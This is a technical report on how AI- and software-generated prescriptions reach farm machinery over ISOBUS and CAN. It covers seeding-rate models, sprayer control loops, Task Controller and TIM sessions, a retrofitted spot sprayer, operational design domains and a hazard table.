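# AI-generated operating scripts for farm machinery: fail-safe design, human oversight and the rules that apply

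## How an AI recommendation becomes a machine setting

Precision agriculture means treating parts of a field differently because soil, weeds and yield vary from place to place. A farmer may want more seed on a good patch than on a poor one, or more herbicide where the weeds are thick. A machine can do this by following a prescription, or script, which is a machine-readable file that lists target settings by location. A controller on the machine carries out the script. The settings are called operating parameters and can be anything a controller can change, such as seeding rate, spray rate, working depth or ground speed.

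Many people write scripts by hand, but increasingly, software on a remote server calculates the values from years of field data and sends the file to the machine. The machine, which weighs several tonnes and may carry a tank of pesticide, then runs a motor or opens a valve based on those statistical estimates. Several computers and, usually, at least one person handle the estimates before the machine acts on them. The system's safety depends a good deal on which of these would catch a bad value.

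### From field data to a moving part

Two patents from Climate, the company behind the farm-data platform FieldView (now Bayer's), set out the whole path. Xu and Lamsal (2023), in *A Method for Recommending Seeding Rate for Corn Seed*, start from test fields where the same corn hybrid has grown at several densities, with the yield on record for each. They fit a curve to each field. Write p for the seeding rate in thousands of seeds per acre and Y for the yield in bushels per acre. Then the logarithm of the yield per plant falls in a straight line as the planting gets denser:

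log(Y/p) = b0 + b1 × p, with b1 negative

which is the same as

Y = p × exp(b0 + b1 × p)

As the seeding rate p increases, yield rises at first because there are more plants, then falls because crowded plants make smaller ears. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at p = −1/b1, so a field with b1 = −1/34 (a made-up but realistic value) yields the most at 34,000 seeds an acre. The software pools the curves from all the test fields and draws random samples from the pool to get a range of best rates. It recommends the median and can show the grower how wide the range is. A further calculation subtracts the cost of the seed from the value of the grain to find the most profitable rate. Because seed costs money, this rate is always somewhat lower than the one with the highest yield.

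Next, the rate has to be put into a file. In the patent's mobile app, the grower sees the field divided into soil zones, can redraw them, and assigns each zone a planting procedure. The app then offers the script for download in a format the controller can read, or sends it straight to the cab computer, often a tablet-sized screen near the driver. The settings can then travel over a CAN bus, the shared wiring and format that a vehicle's control units use to exchange short messages. They go to an electronic control unit (ECU), the small computer that runs one function of a tractor or of an implement, which is a machine that a tractor tows or carries. If the tractor and implement come from different makers, a standard called ISOBUS lets them exchange data. The ECU drives an actuator, such as the electric motor that turns a planter's seed meter, or a pump or valve on a sprayer.

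A patent protects only what its claims cover, and these claims extend to controlling the machine. Xu and Lamsal's first claim ends in a script "downloadable by a controller to control an operating parameter". The system claimed in *Cross-grower study and field targeting* (Dharna, Jacobs and colleagues, 2021) identifies fields likely to yield more at a higher seeding rate and prepares an "executable script". It also transmits the script, which then controls the machine, and the claim includes no step at which a person approves this.

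Neither set of claims includes a safeguard. In Xu and Lamsal's description, the software does some quality control. It removes outliers from the field data, tests its models against past results, and can alert the driver to trouble with the machine. But the description doesn't set a maximum rate, give any condition that would block a script, or explain how the driver takes over. The threshold in Dharna and colleagues' claim is agronomic, based on whether the field would respond enough to extra seed. They also let the grower's intended rate replace the computed one at the planning stage.

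A machine built exactly as these patents describe would carry a setting all the way from the model to the motor with no check to stop a wrong number. This is weak evidence about real products, because a patent has to disclose an invention, not prove that a planter is safe, and the machine's controller may well reject a rate that it cannot deliver.

### The fast loop: holding a rate

A sprayer makes the last step easier to see than a planter does. Take one with a boom 24 m wide, travelling at 12 km/h, with a target of 150 litres per hectare. The pump needs a flow in litres per minute, and the conversion goes like this. At 12 km/h the machine covers 200 m each minute. With a 24 m boom that is 4,800 m², or 0.48 ha, and 0.48 ha at 150 L/ha takes 72 litres. In general

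L/min = L/ha × km/h × m / 600

where the 600 only tidies up the units (60 minutes in an hour, 10,000 m² in a hectare, 1,000 m in a kilometre). So 150 × 12 × 24 / 600 = 72 L/min.

The driver will not hold 12 km/h exactly, so the rate controller runs a continuous feedback loop. It reads the ground speed, calculates the flow needed for the target rate, compares this with the flow meter reading, and adjusts the valve or pump to correct any difference. If the sprayer slows to 8 km/h on a slope, the required flow drops to 48 L/min and the controller reduces the flow to match. The loop runs on the machine, responds within seconds, and needs no connection to a server.

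### The slow loop: choosing the rate

The other loop runs through the farm office and takes weeks or, for seed, a whole season. The machine logs what it applied, where and when, in an as-applied record. That record and the eventual yield go back to the server, and the software uses them for the next recommendation. Dharna and colleagues claim this step too. Their system takes in the yield from a prescribed field, checks whether the prescription had the predicted effect, and sends the result to the other growers in the study, so one field's result, right or wrong, can affect what happens on other farms.

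The fast loop gives no protection against a mistake in the slow one. To see why, split the error in what reaches the ground into two parts:

applied rate − right rate = (applied rate − script rate) + (script rate − right rate)

The rate controller can reduce only the difference between the applied rate and the scripted rate. It has no measurement of the right rate, so even a perfect controller delivers the script's error in full. Suppose the right rate for our sprayer is 150 L/ha, but a faulty weed map has led the model to recommend 180 L/ha. The required flow is now 86.4 L/min. The controller reaches that flow and holds it over every slope, no alarm sounds, and the as-applied record shows 180 L/ha. Checking the record against the script would show no error, although the crop has received 20% too much.

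The slow loop will sometimes correct itself once the results come in, but Xu and Lamsal's curve gives a reason to expect this to be slow. Suppose that bad data have pushed the recommendation to 40,000 seeds an acre in the field whose true best rate is 34,000. By the formula, the yield would be only 1.4% below the peak. The farmer would have bought 18% more seed than the field could use, but the only evidence would be a yield loss small enough for one dry fortnight to hide. The curve's flatness near the top limits the farmer's yield loss in any one year, but it also makes the model's errors harder to detect from the results.

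Errors also pass from the machine back to the model. If the sprayer's flow meter reads 10% low, the controller will raise the true flow to 80 L/min to get a reading of 72. The field then gets about 167 L/ha while the record shows 150, so the model learns to overestimate how well 150 L/ha controls weeds.

### Who writes the script and who releases it

Scripts have three main kinds of author, and they fail in different ways.

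The oldest way to produce a recommendation is to use an agronomic rule. Under a typical soil-test table for phosphorus, a farmer applies extra when the soil is below a critical level, replaces what the crop removes when it is at that level, and applies none when it is above. Anyone can check the calculation by hand, so when a rule-based script is wrong, the likely cause is an input, such as an out-of-date soil test.

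Statistical models like Climate's are harder to check by eye, but they come with an estimate of their uncertainty, and an engineer can test them on fields that were not in their training data. They are least reliable on fields unlike those in that data.

Language models such as ChatGPT are a newer source of recommendations. A precision-agriculture specialist at Michigan State University (MSU) asked ChatGPT for a corn seeding prescription, and MSU's *Precision agriculture* (2026) reviews the answer. ChatGPT proposed 34,000 to 36,000 seeds an acre in the best zones, 32,000 to 34,000 in average ones and 28,000 to 31,000 in poor ones, and suggested exporting the prescription to the planter on a USB stick. The specialist thought the answer looked good at first glance but found that it left out row spacing, hybrid, soil and position in the landscape, which all affect the right rate. ChatGPT would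 sort the field into productivity classes from several years of yields, whereas MSU recommends maps that also set apart the zones whose yield swings from year to year.

Two of those omissions, row spacing and hybrid, are the very inputs that Xu and Lamsal's model requires before it will calculate anything. ChatGPT's ranges look much like the output of such a model, but there is no stated calculation behind them for anyone to redo. The specialist also pointed out that the chatbot already knew of his or her work from earlier conversations, so another user might have got different numbers from the same question. (The categories can blur. A language model that calls up a statistical model and passes on its result is only as good as both.)

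A script can take effect in three ways, regardless of who wrote it. A person may read a recommendation and enter the rate on the cab display, or approve a finished script that the machine then runs. The server may also send a script that the machine runs without anyone's approval, as in the claim by Dharna and colleagues. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, by the Association of Equipment Manufacturers (AEM), a trade body, uses a similar scale for AI in farm equipment: assist, advise and act.

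Approving a script can involve anything from a careful check to a single click. Until recently, moving a script from FieldView to a John Deere display meant carrying it over on a USB stick. In early 2026 the two companies introduced a direct link. According to Food Industry Network's *FieldView prescriptions can now move wirelessly to John Deere Operations Center*, the user selects the files and clicks "Export to Work Plans". The job then appears in Deere's planning software, ready to run. This prevents some errors, such as loading the wrong file or setting up the monitor incorrectly. It probably also removes an occasion when someone would have looked at the file. A script can contain hundreds of zones, and the click that releases it doesn't show that anyone has read them.

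### The vocabulary of ISO 18497-1

The international standard for automated farm machinery has its own terms, and they do not line up with degrees of approval. ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024), known by its number, ISO 18497-1, sorts machine functions by whether an operator controls them while they work:

- **Partially automated:** some functions run automatically, but an operator stays in control throughout the operating cycle (the complete set of tasks in a job). ISO's example is an implement that keeps its own height at a set point the operator controls.
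- **Semi-autonomous:** automated functions run without operator interaction for part of the cycle.
- **Autonomous:** they run that way for all of it.

ISO states that none of these is a level or category of machine. The committee chose not to use the six-level scale for self-driving cars because it judged farm machines and their functions too varied for it. ISO defines "automatic" as following defined rules and expressly allows those rules to include artificial intelligence, so a setting computed by AI has no category of its own.

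The example sprayer is partially automated when the driver sets 150 L/ha and a controller holds that rate. It is semi-autonomous if the driver steers it to the field, gets out and leaves it to spray alone. The category is less clear when a script changes the rate while the driver sits in the cab. Starting and stopping a function count as operator interaction, which suggests the sprayer is partially automated. But the set point comes from a file, and ISO gives a set point that the machine controls by itself as an example of autonomous operation.

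Programming and setting up a machine do not count as operator interaction. If a farmer reviews and approves an entire script and then sends out a sprayer with no driver, the sprayer is still in autonomous mode. A driver may also be at the wheel of a machine whose script nobody has read. A designer therefore has to decide separately whether a person must approve the script and whether the machine will run autonomously.

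The standard mainly addresses injury to operators and bystanders. The European edition of the ISO text has an annex that matches its clauses to EU machinery requirements. The annex marks the requirement on pesticide application rate "not covered".

### What is on sale and what is not

Scripts that a person approves are ordinary commercial products. One example is the FieldView link, which has gone first to selected US customers. Another is FarmENGAGE, a platform from the tractor maker AGCO. According to AgriNews (2025), farmers can use it to create variable-rate prescriptions for fleets that mix AGCO machines with John Deere, Case IH and New Holland models.

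Some sprayers on the market now choose their own rate as they drive. John Deere (2025) announced in January 2025 that more of its See & Spray machines would vary the rate from live sensing, without a prescription built beforehand. Case IH's SenseApply does something similar with a camera on the cab roof. *Case IH Highlights New Precision Tech at Agritechnica* (Zimmerman, 2025) reports that the camera covers up to 15 m ahead and that the system works at up to 40 km/h. At that speed, a sprayer travels 15 m in about 1.4 seconds; at our sprayer's 12 km/h, it takes 4.5 seconds. Nobody can approve individual settings that quickly, so the driver approves the function by switching it on. The machine then chooses the rate, which elsewhere is chosen in the slow loop.

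Driverless machines are also on sale, but for a narrower range of jobs. John Deere (2025) offered autonomous tillage through its dealers from autumn 2025, which lets a tractor keep working overnight. In a report, Hexagon, which sells positioning equipment for such machines, expects hybrids to come before fully driverless farms. The farmer would drive to the field and then hand over, which is semi-autonomous in ISO's sense. FarmingUK's *Driverless tractors promise farm savings but hurdles remain, report finds* (2026) lists poor mobile coverage among the obstacles in Hexagon's report, along with the need for machines that keep working safely when the connection drops, so a design that waits for a server mid-field would be unsuitable.

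Language models have reached farmers as advisers. On 31 August 2026, Deere launched an assistant called JD inside the software where its customers keep their field data. It can compare seed varieties or suggest why a field has so many weeds. *Deere launches Into AI Race With 'JD'* (Reichenberger, 2026) reports that the first versions cannot make decisions or act in the cab, but that Kevin Seidl, who leads the product team, would like JD to help create work plans and field boundaries later. Deere is also testing how to put the assistant on its in-cab displays, according to AgNavigator's *‘A whole other level of analysis,’ John Deere reveals AI chatbot* (2026). A smaller company, Intelinair, launched an agent in June that answers growers' questions about particular fields, according to Food Online's *AGMRI AI Agent Now In Use For Field-Level Agronomic Decisions*. Neither product sends a setting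 to a machine. But Deere displays run work plans, so an assistant that drafts those plans would be one click away from sending one.

Patent filings are at about the same stage. In September 2024, Deere applied for a patent on adjusting the guidance that generative tools give by inferring what the user means to ask. The application, which concerns advice to a person, was still under examination as of April 2026, according to Prosecution Insights' *Interrogative Inference System and Methods for Adjusting Guidance*. Another application listed by Prosecution Insights claims scripts that an implement's controller executes, but the examiner's summary describes mathematical concepts, with no mention of a language model. Researchers have used ChatGPT to turn plain-language requests into task plans for field robots, but the robots' job was to collect data.

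## How commands travel between tractor and implement

Once a script is in the cab, its settings travel to the implement over the CAN bus. Some devices along the way can reject a value, while others pass on whatever arrives. An engineer can tell them apart by recording the messages with a laptop and an adapter, then decoding them.

### Reading a CAN message

Every ECU on a CAN bus connects to the same pair of twisted wires. A message, or frame, consists of an identifier, up to eight bytes of data and some bits for error checking. All the ECUs receive it, and each uses or ignores it depending on the identifier. If two ECUs start sending at once, the frame with the lower identifier goes through and the other ECU tries again, so urgent messages get low identifiers.

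On farm machinery, the identifier has 29 bits and holds the message's priority, the sender's address and a parameter group number, which indicates the kind of data that follows. The fifth edition of ISO 11783-3 (ISO, 2026) sets the current rules for packing messages into frames.

Motalab (2025), in *Towards Developing Standardized Precision Agriculture Boom Sprayer via Hybrid Communication Network*, gives the example message identifier 0CFE4926, written in hexadecimal. The 0C encodes priority 3, on a scale from 0 (most urgent) to 7. FE49 is the group for ground speed and distance, and 26 is the sender's address. The first two data bytes give the speed in thousandths of a metre per second, with the low byte first. Our example sprayer travels at 12 km/h, or 3.333 m/s, so the value is 3,333, or 0D05 in hexadecimal, and the bytes are sent as 05 0D.

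The pitch angle of the rear hitch, the lifting arms at the back of a tractor, travels in bytes 5 and 6 of group 61697, at 0.002 degrees per bit. The raw number cannot be negative, so the receiver must subtract a fixed offset from any signal that can have negative values. J1939, the truck standard on which ISOBUS builds, subtracts 64 degrees from angles at this scale. If the bytes are DC 82, the number is hexadecimal 82DC (low byte first), or 33,500, which scales to 67 degrees. If the hitch signal follows the J1939 convention, the true pitch is 3 degrees; without the offset, the angle would be far too steep for a hitch. The ISOBUS data dictionary lists each signal's scale and offset, which are worth checking before trusting a decoded value.

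Speed and hitch pitch are broadcast. Other messages go to one receiver, whose address is part of the identifier. For example, an identifier ending in CB81F7 marks a message in group CB00 sent from address F7 to address 81.

Addresses can change because a farmer may plug any implement into any tractor. Each ECU therefore has a permanent 64-bit NAME and claims an address when it starts up. If two ECUs claim the same address, the one with the lower NAME keeps it and the other must try another address. An implement ties its connection to the NAME, so the connection can recover after a change of address (Oksanen, 2026). Address 81 may be a sprayer in one recording and a spreader in the next, so anyone reading a recording needs to find the address claims first.

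At 250 kbit/s, the cable is slow by modern standards. It can carry about 1,800 messages a second, and Motalab cites advice to use no more than 45–50% of its capacity. Oksanen (2026), in *ISO FastLane*, reports that planters, sprayers and cab displays already run into this limit, and that over a decade of searching for a faster successor has not produced a standard. Any confirmation messages a designer adds have to fit within the same limit.

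### A Task Controller session

The Task Controller, an ISOBUS function usually built into the cab display, carries out a script. It exchanges all its messages with the implement in one parameter group, 51968 (CB00 in hexadecimal), and a code in the first data byte shows what each message is for. *Client API*, from AgIsoStack++, an open-source library for building ISOBUS devices, lists the steps of a session in order.

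After power-up, the implement waits a mandatory six seconds. It then listens for the status message that the Task Controller broadcasts every two seconds, and starts sending its own status at the same interval. The two exchange version numbers and the features they support. A Task Controller may be able to keep totals, switch boom sections by satellite position or run a variable-rate script. Makers can sell these features separately, so a display with a Task Controller may not be able to run a script.

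The implement describes itself to the Task Controller by uploading a tree of objects that lists its parts, their dimensions and the values it can report or let the Task Controller set. For our sprayer, the tree might contain a tank, a 24 m boom in eight sections of 3 m, and a settable target rate. The Task Controller checks the description and can reject it. On a John Deere display, an implement that fails validation shows up as "Implement Failed to load" and will not work, according to John Deere's *Troubleshoot Controller*. This check can find a badly formed description but not a wrong measurement. AgIsoStack++'s *Task Controller Basics* calls the description the authoritative source of implement geometry on the machine, so if the description gives the 24 m boom as 21 m, the Task Controller will work with 21 m.

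Farm software loads the script by exporting the job to the display in a standard XML format. The operator may then have to start the job manually. Outback Guidance's *Task Overview* describes one terminal on which the machine cannot apply product until the operator has done so.

**Target values go out by position.** As the sprayer moves, the Task Controller compares its satellite position with the zones in the script and sends the rate for the zone. A command for 150 L/ha could have these eight data bytes:

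23 00 01 00 60 E3 16 00

The 3 in the first byte means "value". The 2 beside it and the second byte together give the element number, 2, which in this example is the implement's boom. The next two bytes, 01 00, identify data type 1, the target volume per area. The last four bytes, read low byte first, give 1,500,000 in hundredths of a cubic millimetre per square metre, so the command is for 15,000 mm³/m², or 150 L/ha. If the faulty weed map from the previous section raises the rate to 180 L/ha, the last four bytes become 40 77 1B 00 and the rest of the message stays the same.

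The command must be sent early because pumps and motors take time to respond. Väderstad's seed drill manual, *Task Control*, tells the operator to enter this delay in milliseconds and gives 1,000 ms as an example. At 12 km/h, a sprayer with that delay would travel 3.3 m before the new rate took effect. A wrong delay setting would misplace every rate change, even if the script were correct.

**The implement can accept or reject a command.** AgIsoStack++'s *Server API* includes error codes for values that the Task Controller is not allowed to set, that do not fit the definition of their data type, or that are outside the device's operational range. The Task Controller can request an acknowledgement, which returns any error codes. If it does not, a rejection may become visible only when the reported rate fails to change.

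How much an implement refuses depends on who programmed it. AgIsoStack++'s *Task Controller Client*, a tutorial for implement developers, says that a Task Controller expects every settable value to be writable, "so you should basically never return false". That is good advice for making different brands work together, but a developer who followed it literally would leave out the range check. An implement should use the range error, which exists to reject out-of-range values. The check covers only what the machine can deliver, so it would not stop a sprayer whose pump can supply 86.4 L/min from accepting 180 L/ha.

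The implement sends actual values back to the Task Controller, and these reports supply the as-applied record. The Task Controller can set the implement to report at set times or distances, or when a value changes by a given amount or crosses a threshold. Oksanen puts the practical limit at about ten reports a second for each variable, or one every 33 cm for our sprayer.

The tractor and implement each treat the other as disconnected after six seconds without a status message, which is three missed messages. The implement must then repeat the start-up procedure. In six seconds at 12 km/h, our sprayer covers 20 m and would apply 7.2 litres if it kept its last target. That is a long time to wait before responding to a lost connection, and how the machine should respond is a question of safe-state design.

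An implement could also be programmed to spray only when a field in the Task Controller's status message shows that a task is active. But according to AgIsoStack++'s documentation, some Task Controllers, including John Deere's, always report an active task, so an implement cannot rely on that field to keep its valves closed.

To trace a setting through a session, start recording before the implement connects. The element numbers mean nothing without the implement's description, so the recording needs to include the upload. (The implement may skip the upload if the Task Controller has a matching description from an earlier day. Deleting the stored copy forces a new one.) Then:

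1. Find the address claims and note which device has which address.
2. Filter for group 51968 and look for the target value, checking the sender's address, because commands and reports can use the same "value" code.
3. Look for an acknowledgement with an error code.
4. Compare the target with the actual values that follow.

If the target is already wrong at step 2, the fault lies in the script or the Task Controller. If the target is right but the actual value never approaches it, the implement has rejected the command or cannot carry it out.

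Any ECU on the implement bus may interrupt the work by broadcasting "Stop implement operations", usually because someone has pressed a button in the cab. AgIsoStack++'s *ISOBUS Shortcut Button (ISB)* quotes the rule that all implements must then begin to stop. It also recommends that an implement check for this message at least every 100 ms. The rule applies to implements, so a designer shouldn't count on the message to stop the tractor.

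### When the implement commands the tractor

A Task Controller sends settings to the implement. Tractor Implement Management (TIM) lets the implement send commands the other way. Kubota's *Tractor Implement Management (TIM)* (2022) lists the functions that an implement can control on its M7003 tractor, or soon would:

- travel speed and direction
- the power take-off, a shaft that drives the implement's machinery
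- the front and rear linkages that raise and lower implements
- the hydraulic valves

Other TIM systems include steering.

Kubota's example is a round baler, which gathers cut hay and rolls it into bales. Without TIM, the driver performs about ten steps for each bale, including braking, starting the binding, opening the tailgate and speeding up again. With TIM, the driver presses the accelerator and steers, and the baler does the rest. The commands can also come from an AI system. Zeltwanger and Fischer (2025) report that, at the Agritechnica trade fair, the manufacturer Claas showed an AI-based baler that controls the speed of the tractor towing it.

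Because a wrong speed command can hurt someone, TIM has an entry check that ordinary Task Controller sessions lack. The Agricultural Industry Electronics Foundation (AEF), an industry body, runs the check and describes it in *The implement controls the tractor (TIM)*. A manufacturer submits its tractor or implement to a conformance test, and AEF issues a digital certificate for products that pass. When a tractor and implement first connect, each verifies the other's certificate, and they exchange a shared key. They check the key again at every startup, and TIM stays off if the check fails.

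The driver must also switch TIM on. On the Kubota, the owner first buys a licence from the dealer to unlock it. The driver then typically enables it on the tractor's display and starts the automatic work from the implement's controls, although the steps differ between makes.

After that, the implement sends requests, which the tractor either carries out or rejects. It can reject a request for a function that it lacks or that the driver has not enabled, or for a speed outside its limits. A session normally ends when the driver brakes or moves the relevant control, when messages stop arriving, or when either machine detects a fault. A builder should take the TIM timeouts from AEF's Guideline 023, which contains the detailed rules, because the six-second timeout of a Task Controller session would be far too long for a tractor moving at the wrong speed.

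TIM is still an AEF specification. CiA (2025), the trade association for CAN technology, says AEF intends to submit its specifications to ISO once they are mature and manufacturers have tested them together. AEF also requires manufacturers to declare that they alone are responsible for their products' safety, so a certificate should not be read as a safety approval.

A script has no direct access to TIM, but it can affect the tractor's speed indirectly. Suppose our sprayer is a trailed model with TIM, its pump can deliver at most 80 L/min, and its software slows the tractor when the pump can't keep up. At 12 km/h, the faulty 180 L/ha script needs 86.4 L/min. The sprayer would send a request to slow to 11.1 km/h, and nothing in that request would cause the tractor to reject it. An agronomic error would have changed the tractor's speed even though every certificate was valid and every message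 correct. This slowdown is harmless, but a hazard analysis that treats application rate and speed as separate would miss the link between them.

### Replaying a recorded sequence

At the end of each pass through a field, the operator typically lifts the implement, slows down, turns and lowers the implement again. Sequence control, specified in ISO 11783-14 (ISO, 2013), can automate these actions. The system records functions that the operator activates on the tractor or implement and replays them on the operator's command.

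A TIM baler opens its tailgate when a sensor shows that the bale is ready, whereas a recorded sequence opens it at the point where the operator did so during recording. The sequence is easier to predict, and a person has already carried it out at least once, but in a particular field and with a particular implement attached. Replaying it does not check whether the space behind the machine is clear, so the operator has to look before starting it.

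As ISO describes this system, its sequences come from the operator's own actions, not from a computed script. If a developer let software write them, the same replay function would run them without the human trial run that makes a recording fairly trustworthy.

### Connecting a vision system to a Case IH Patriot 3240

Some AI systems do not fit any of these routes. Motalab wanted to add spot spraying to an existing Case IH Patriot 3240, a self-propelled sprayer with 60 nozzles on a boom about 36 m wide. Cameras would find weeds, and only the nozzles above them would open.

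The Patriot has three CAN buses: one for the engine and other vehicle functions, an ISOBUS implement bus, and one for the nozzles. The tractor ECU acts as a gateway between the first two and passes on data such as ground speed. On the implement bus, Motalab found the display at address 26, the Task Controller at F7 and the product controller, which manages the spray, at 81. A message sending a target rate from the Task Controller to the product controller would therefore have the identifier from the earlier example, which ends in CB81F7.

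Motalab left the factory spraying system in place and built a second one beside it, with its own bus, pumps, controller and 60 valves. Three small computers connect the parts:

- A vision node collects detections from the camera computers over Ethernet and turns them into nozzle commands.
- A filter copies selected messages, such as speed and position, from the factory bus to the new one and discards everything else.
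- A logger records the traffic on the new bus.

Every 40 ms the vision node calculates which nozzles should be open and sends four frames. Each data byte controls two nozzles, so four eight-byte frames are enough for 64 nozzles. The work takes 16 ms, leaving 24 ms to spare in each cycle. The frames raised the bus load from 16.1% to about 22%, well below the recommended limit.

The node also needs the ground speed. In an earlier version, each valve stayed open for a fixed 400 ms, and the strip sprayed for a single target grew from 345 mm at 3.2 km/h to 1,070 mm at 9.7 km/h. The later version reads the speed message and divides 2,576 by the speed in km/h to get the opening time in milliseconds. The strip was then 715 mm long at all three test speeds. This improvement depends on an accurate speed message. If the message showed half the true speed, each valve would stay open twice as long as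 it should.

The tests covered communication thoroughly but spraying much less. On the Patriot, eight computers sent simulated detections equivalent to the output of 30 cameras, and the node processed all 450,000 messages. Real cameras controlled 12 nozzles on a small utility vehicle, with printed photographs of a grass weed as targets. Motalab leaves trials with pesticide to future work.

The Patriot's alternator supplies at most 2.76 kW, and Motalab estimated that the factory spraying equipment uses about 1.1 kW of it. The full vision system needs another 4 kW, so he added a second alternator and a battery pack.

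The separate bus is the design's best safety feature. The filter allows only a short list of messages to cross between the buses, and the factory sprayer does not depend on the cameras. But the filter and the vision node both connect to both buses, and only their software prevents them from sending commands to the factory system.

The study also shows that the bus enforces little. The vision node claims address 1C, which the satellite receiver on the factory bus also uses. Motalab reports that their messages do not collide because they belong to different groups. Their identifiers do differ, but address claiming is also meant to let an ECU tell senders apart by address. Once the filter copies the receiver's messages to the new bus, an ECU there cannot do this for these two senders. The filter and the logger claim no address, but the filter can still send messages.

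The nozzle commands bypass the Task Controller too. They use a format specific to the valve manufacturer, Pentair, so the Task Controller's error codes don't apply to them. The vision node uses a length check and a checksum to confirm that each camera message has arrived complete, but a complete message that wrongly reports a weed will still open the nozzle.

### Which device can refuse a command

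| Route | What a script can change | Who can refuse | What is not checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Controller | Target rates and other values that the implement marks as settable | The Task Controller can reject the implement's description; the implement can reject a value it cannot set or deliver | Whether the rate suits the crop; whether the description matches the real machine |
| TIM | Nothing directly, but a new target may lead the implement to request a different tractor speed or other function | The tractor, if the key check fails or the function is unavailable; the driver, by leaving TIM off | Whether the reason for the request is sound |
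| Sequence control | Nothing, since the operator records the actions | The operator, by not starting the replay | Whether the surroundings and implement are the same as during recording |
| Added device with its own commands, as on the Patriot | Whatever the receiving controller obeys, such as single nozzles | The receiving controller, if its maker built in a check; a filter between buses, by blocking the message | Who sent the command; whether the detection and the speed behind it are right |

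## Setting the limits of the job and rating its hazards

A designer has to specify in advance where, when and for which task the automated function may work, because none of the devices between a script and the moving parts checks whether a command suits the field and the conditions. Engineers call this specification the operational design domain (ODD). They can then list what could go wrong within the ODD, rate how badly it could hurt someone, and work out how reliable each control needs to be.

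### Where and when the machine may work

The operational design domain (ODD) comes from self-driving cars, where it might restrict a car to certain roads or to fair weather. Farm machines need a fuller definition because they change the ground they drive over. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) proposes one, called the Ag-ODD. Felske and Redenius work for an electronics subsidiary of Claas, but the idea has wider backing in the industry. *Agricultural Industry Initiatives on Autonomy* (Happich, Grever and Schöning, 2025) puts it at the centre of autonomy work by AEF and the German engineering association VDMA. Each manufacturer would write the definition for its own machine.

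The designer starts from a use case, such as tilling a field of wheat stubble, and derives three inputs from it: what the function has to do, what the system can do, and the results of a hazard analysis. This is circular, because the designer can't analyse the hazards without knowing where the machine will work. Felske and colleagues therefore repeat the process until the answers stop changing.

An Ag-ODD has four categories. Scenery covers soil, slope and crop. Environment covers weather, light, dust and network signal. Dynamic objects are people, animals and machines. Process describes how the work changes the field. Each change has a starting condition, a trigger and an end condition. For example, a crop 70 cm high becomes 20 cm high when it meets the cutter bar. On our sprayer, "unsprayed" would become "sprayed" when the boom passes with its nozzles open. If the Ag-ODD allows only unsprayed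 ground, a second pass over the same strip falls outside it, so the script is no longer right for that strip once the machine has run it.

Anything not listed in the Ag-ODD is outside it. Listing an item includes everything under that item unless the designer narrows it, so "tractors" includes every tractor unless the designer writes something narrower, such as "green tractors under 200 kW". This keeps the list short, but a designer who lists "fields" and forgets to limit the slope has included fields of any slope.

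To find such gaps, the team writes scenarios and compares them with the Ag-ODD. Felske and colleagues build each scenario from seven layers:

1. the shape and state of the ground
2. fixed features, such as roads or woods
3. temporary changes to these, such as a construction site
4. objects, including people and animals
5. weather and light
6. digital information, such as a planned route
7. the farming process, which permanently alters the other layers

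The first six layers come from PEGASUS, a method for testing self-driving cars, and the seventh is an addition. A script would belong in layer 6, and its effects on the field in layer 7.

If a scenario crosses a limit of the Ag-ODD, the team changes the scenario or the Ag-ODD. If no scenario covers some part of the Ag-ODD, the team writes more scenarios or removes that part. After every change, they go back to the three inputs. They finish when nobody can think of a scenario that would force another change, so the quality of the result depends on the people thinking of scenarios. Shutske's *Autonomous Agricultural Tractors* calls not anticipating what could happen "a failure of imagination" and suggests bringing dealers, service staff and operators into the sessions.

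One use case in the paper is autonomous cultivation. At first, the tractor may work day and night on any European field with stubble up to 15 cm high, as long as no rain or snow is falling. It must detect people but need not detect other objects. Scenarios then add further limits. One in the foothills of the Alps sets a maximum slope of 10%, one with a walker on a snow-covered field rules out snow and frozen soil, and one with dense fog in Denmark sets a minimum visibility of 50 m. The paper also limits the job to Germany, because collecting data on every European condition would be too complex, and to one tractor model and one implement.

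In another scenario, a very tall person stands half hidden behind crop residue. The imagined detection software might mistake this person for a tree, so Felske and colleagues exclude people of 2 m or more from the Ag-ODD. This is a bad way to use an ODD, because an exclusion reduces risk only if the machine can detect the condition or someone on the farm can prevent it. A machine can measure slope and visibility and stop when they pass a limit, but excluding tall people on paper doesn't keep them out of the field. The examples are deliberately simplified, but the other use case, a wheat harvest, is a better model. Felske and colleagues begin by allowing people only inside machines, then add people to the Ag-ODD because nobody can effectively keep them out.

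An Ag-ODD can also contain smaller ones, such as one for driving and one for controlling the implement. The recommendation software needs its own Ag-ODD. For Climate's seeding model, for example, it would list the hybrids, soils and regions on which the model has data. A field may then be within the limits for driving but outside those for the recommendation, and the machine would drive it safely while applying a rate that the model's data don't support.

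### Keeping the machine inside its zone

The ODD describes kinds of places, while an operating zone is one particular place with a boundary. According to the scope published by the British standards body BSI, ISO 18497-3 gives design principles for systems that prevent a machine from crossing that boundary unintentionally. The boundary may be physical, like a hedge or a fence, or virtual, like a line on a map. The principles cover boundary detection, operational limits, monitoring, and faults and failures. The zone itself is outside the scope, so a machine could meet the standard even if its boundary was drawn in the wrong place.

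Our sprayer measures the position of its satellite antenna, which sits near the middle of the machine. The boom reaches 12 m to either side of the antenna, so a limit on the antenna's position has to lie at least 12 m inside the hedge along the sides of the field. At the ends, the sprayer needs room to stop. Assuming a one-second delay and braking at 2 m/s², the stopping distance is 3.3 + 2.8 = 6.1 m at 12 km/h and 13.3 m at 20 km/h. The designer must add the distance from the antenna to the front of the tractor and a margin for position error. Even if the machine stops in time, spray that has already left the nozzles can drift over the field boundary.

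Virtual boundaries and scripts are both files, and the same server could produce both. If a driverless machine used a computed boundary as its operating zone, an error in that boundary could send the machine onto a road, which is far more serious than a wrong seeding rate.

### What each setting can do

The next step is to list the hazards. Grain Producers Australia's *Code of Practice Agricultural Mobile Field Machinery with Autonomous Functions in Australia* (2021) recommends several methods, including the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). In a HAZOP, a team takes one setting at a time and works out what would happen if it were too high, too low or applied at the wrong time. A first pass through the settings in this report might give the following.

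| Setting | Injury | Environmental damage | Crop or money loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground speed | Machine hits someone or overturns | More drift from a bouncing boom | Uneven application, broken boom |
| Steering | Machine drives into a person, a ditch or traffic | Spray reaches a stream | Crushed rows, gaps and overlaps |
| Hydraulics | Implement drops on someone; raised boom touches a power line | Oil spill from a burst hose | Bent implement |
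| Power take-off | Shaft starts while someone clears a blockage | Little | Broken drive |
| Working depth | Tine strikes a gas pipe or a cable | Soil erosion | Wasted fuel, broken tines |
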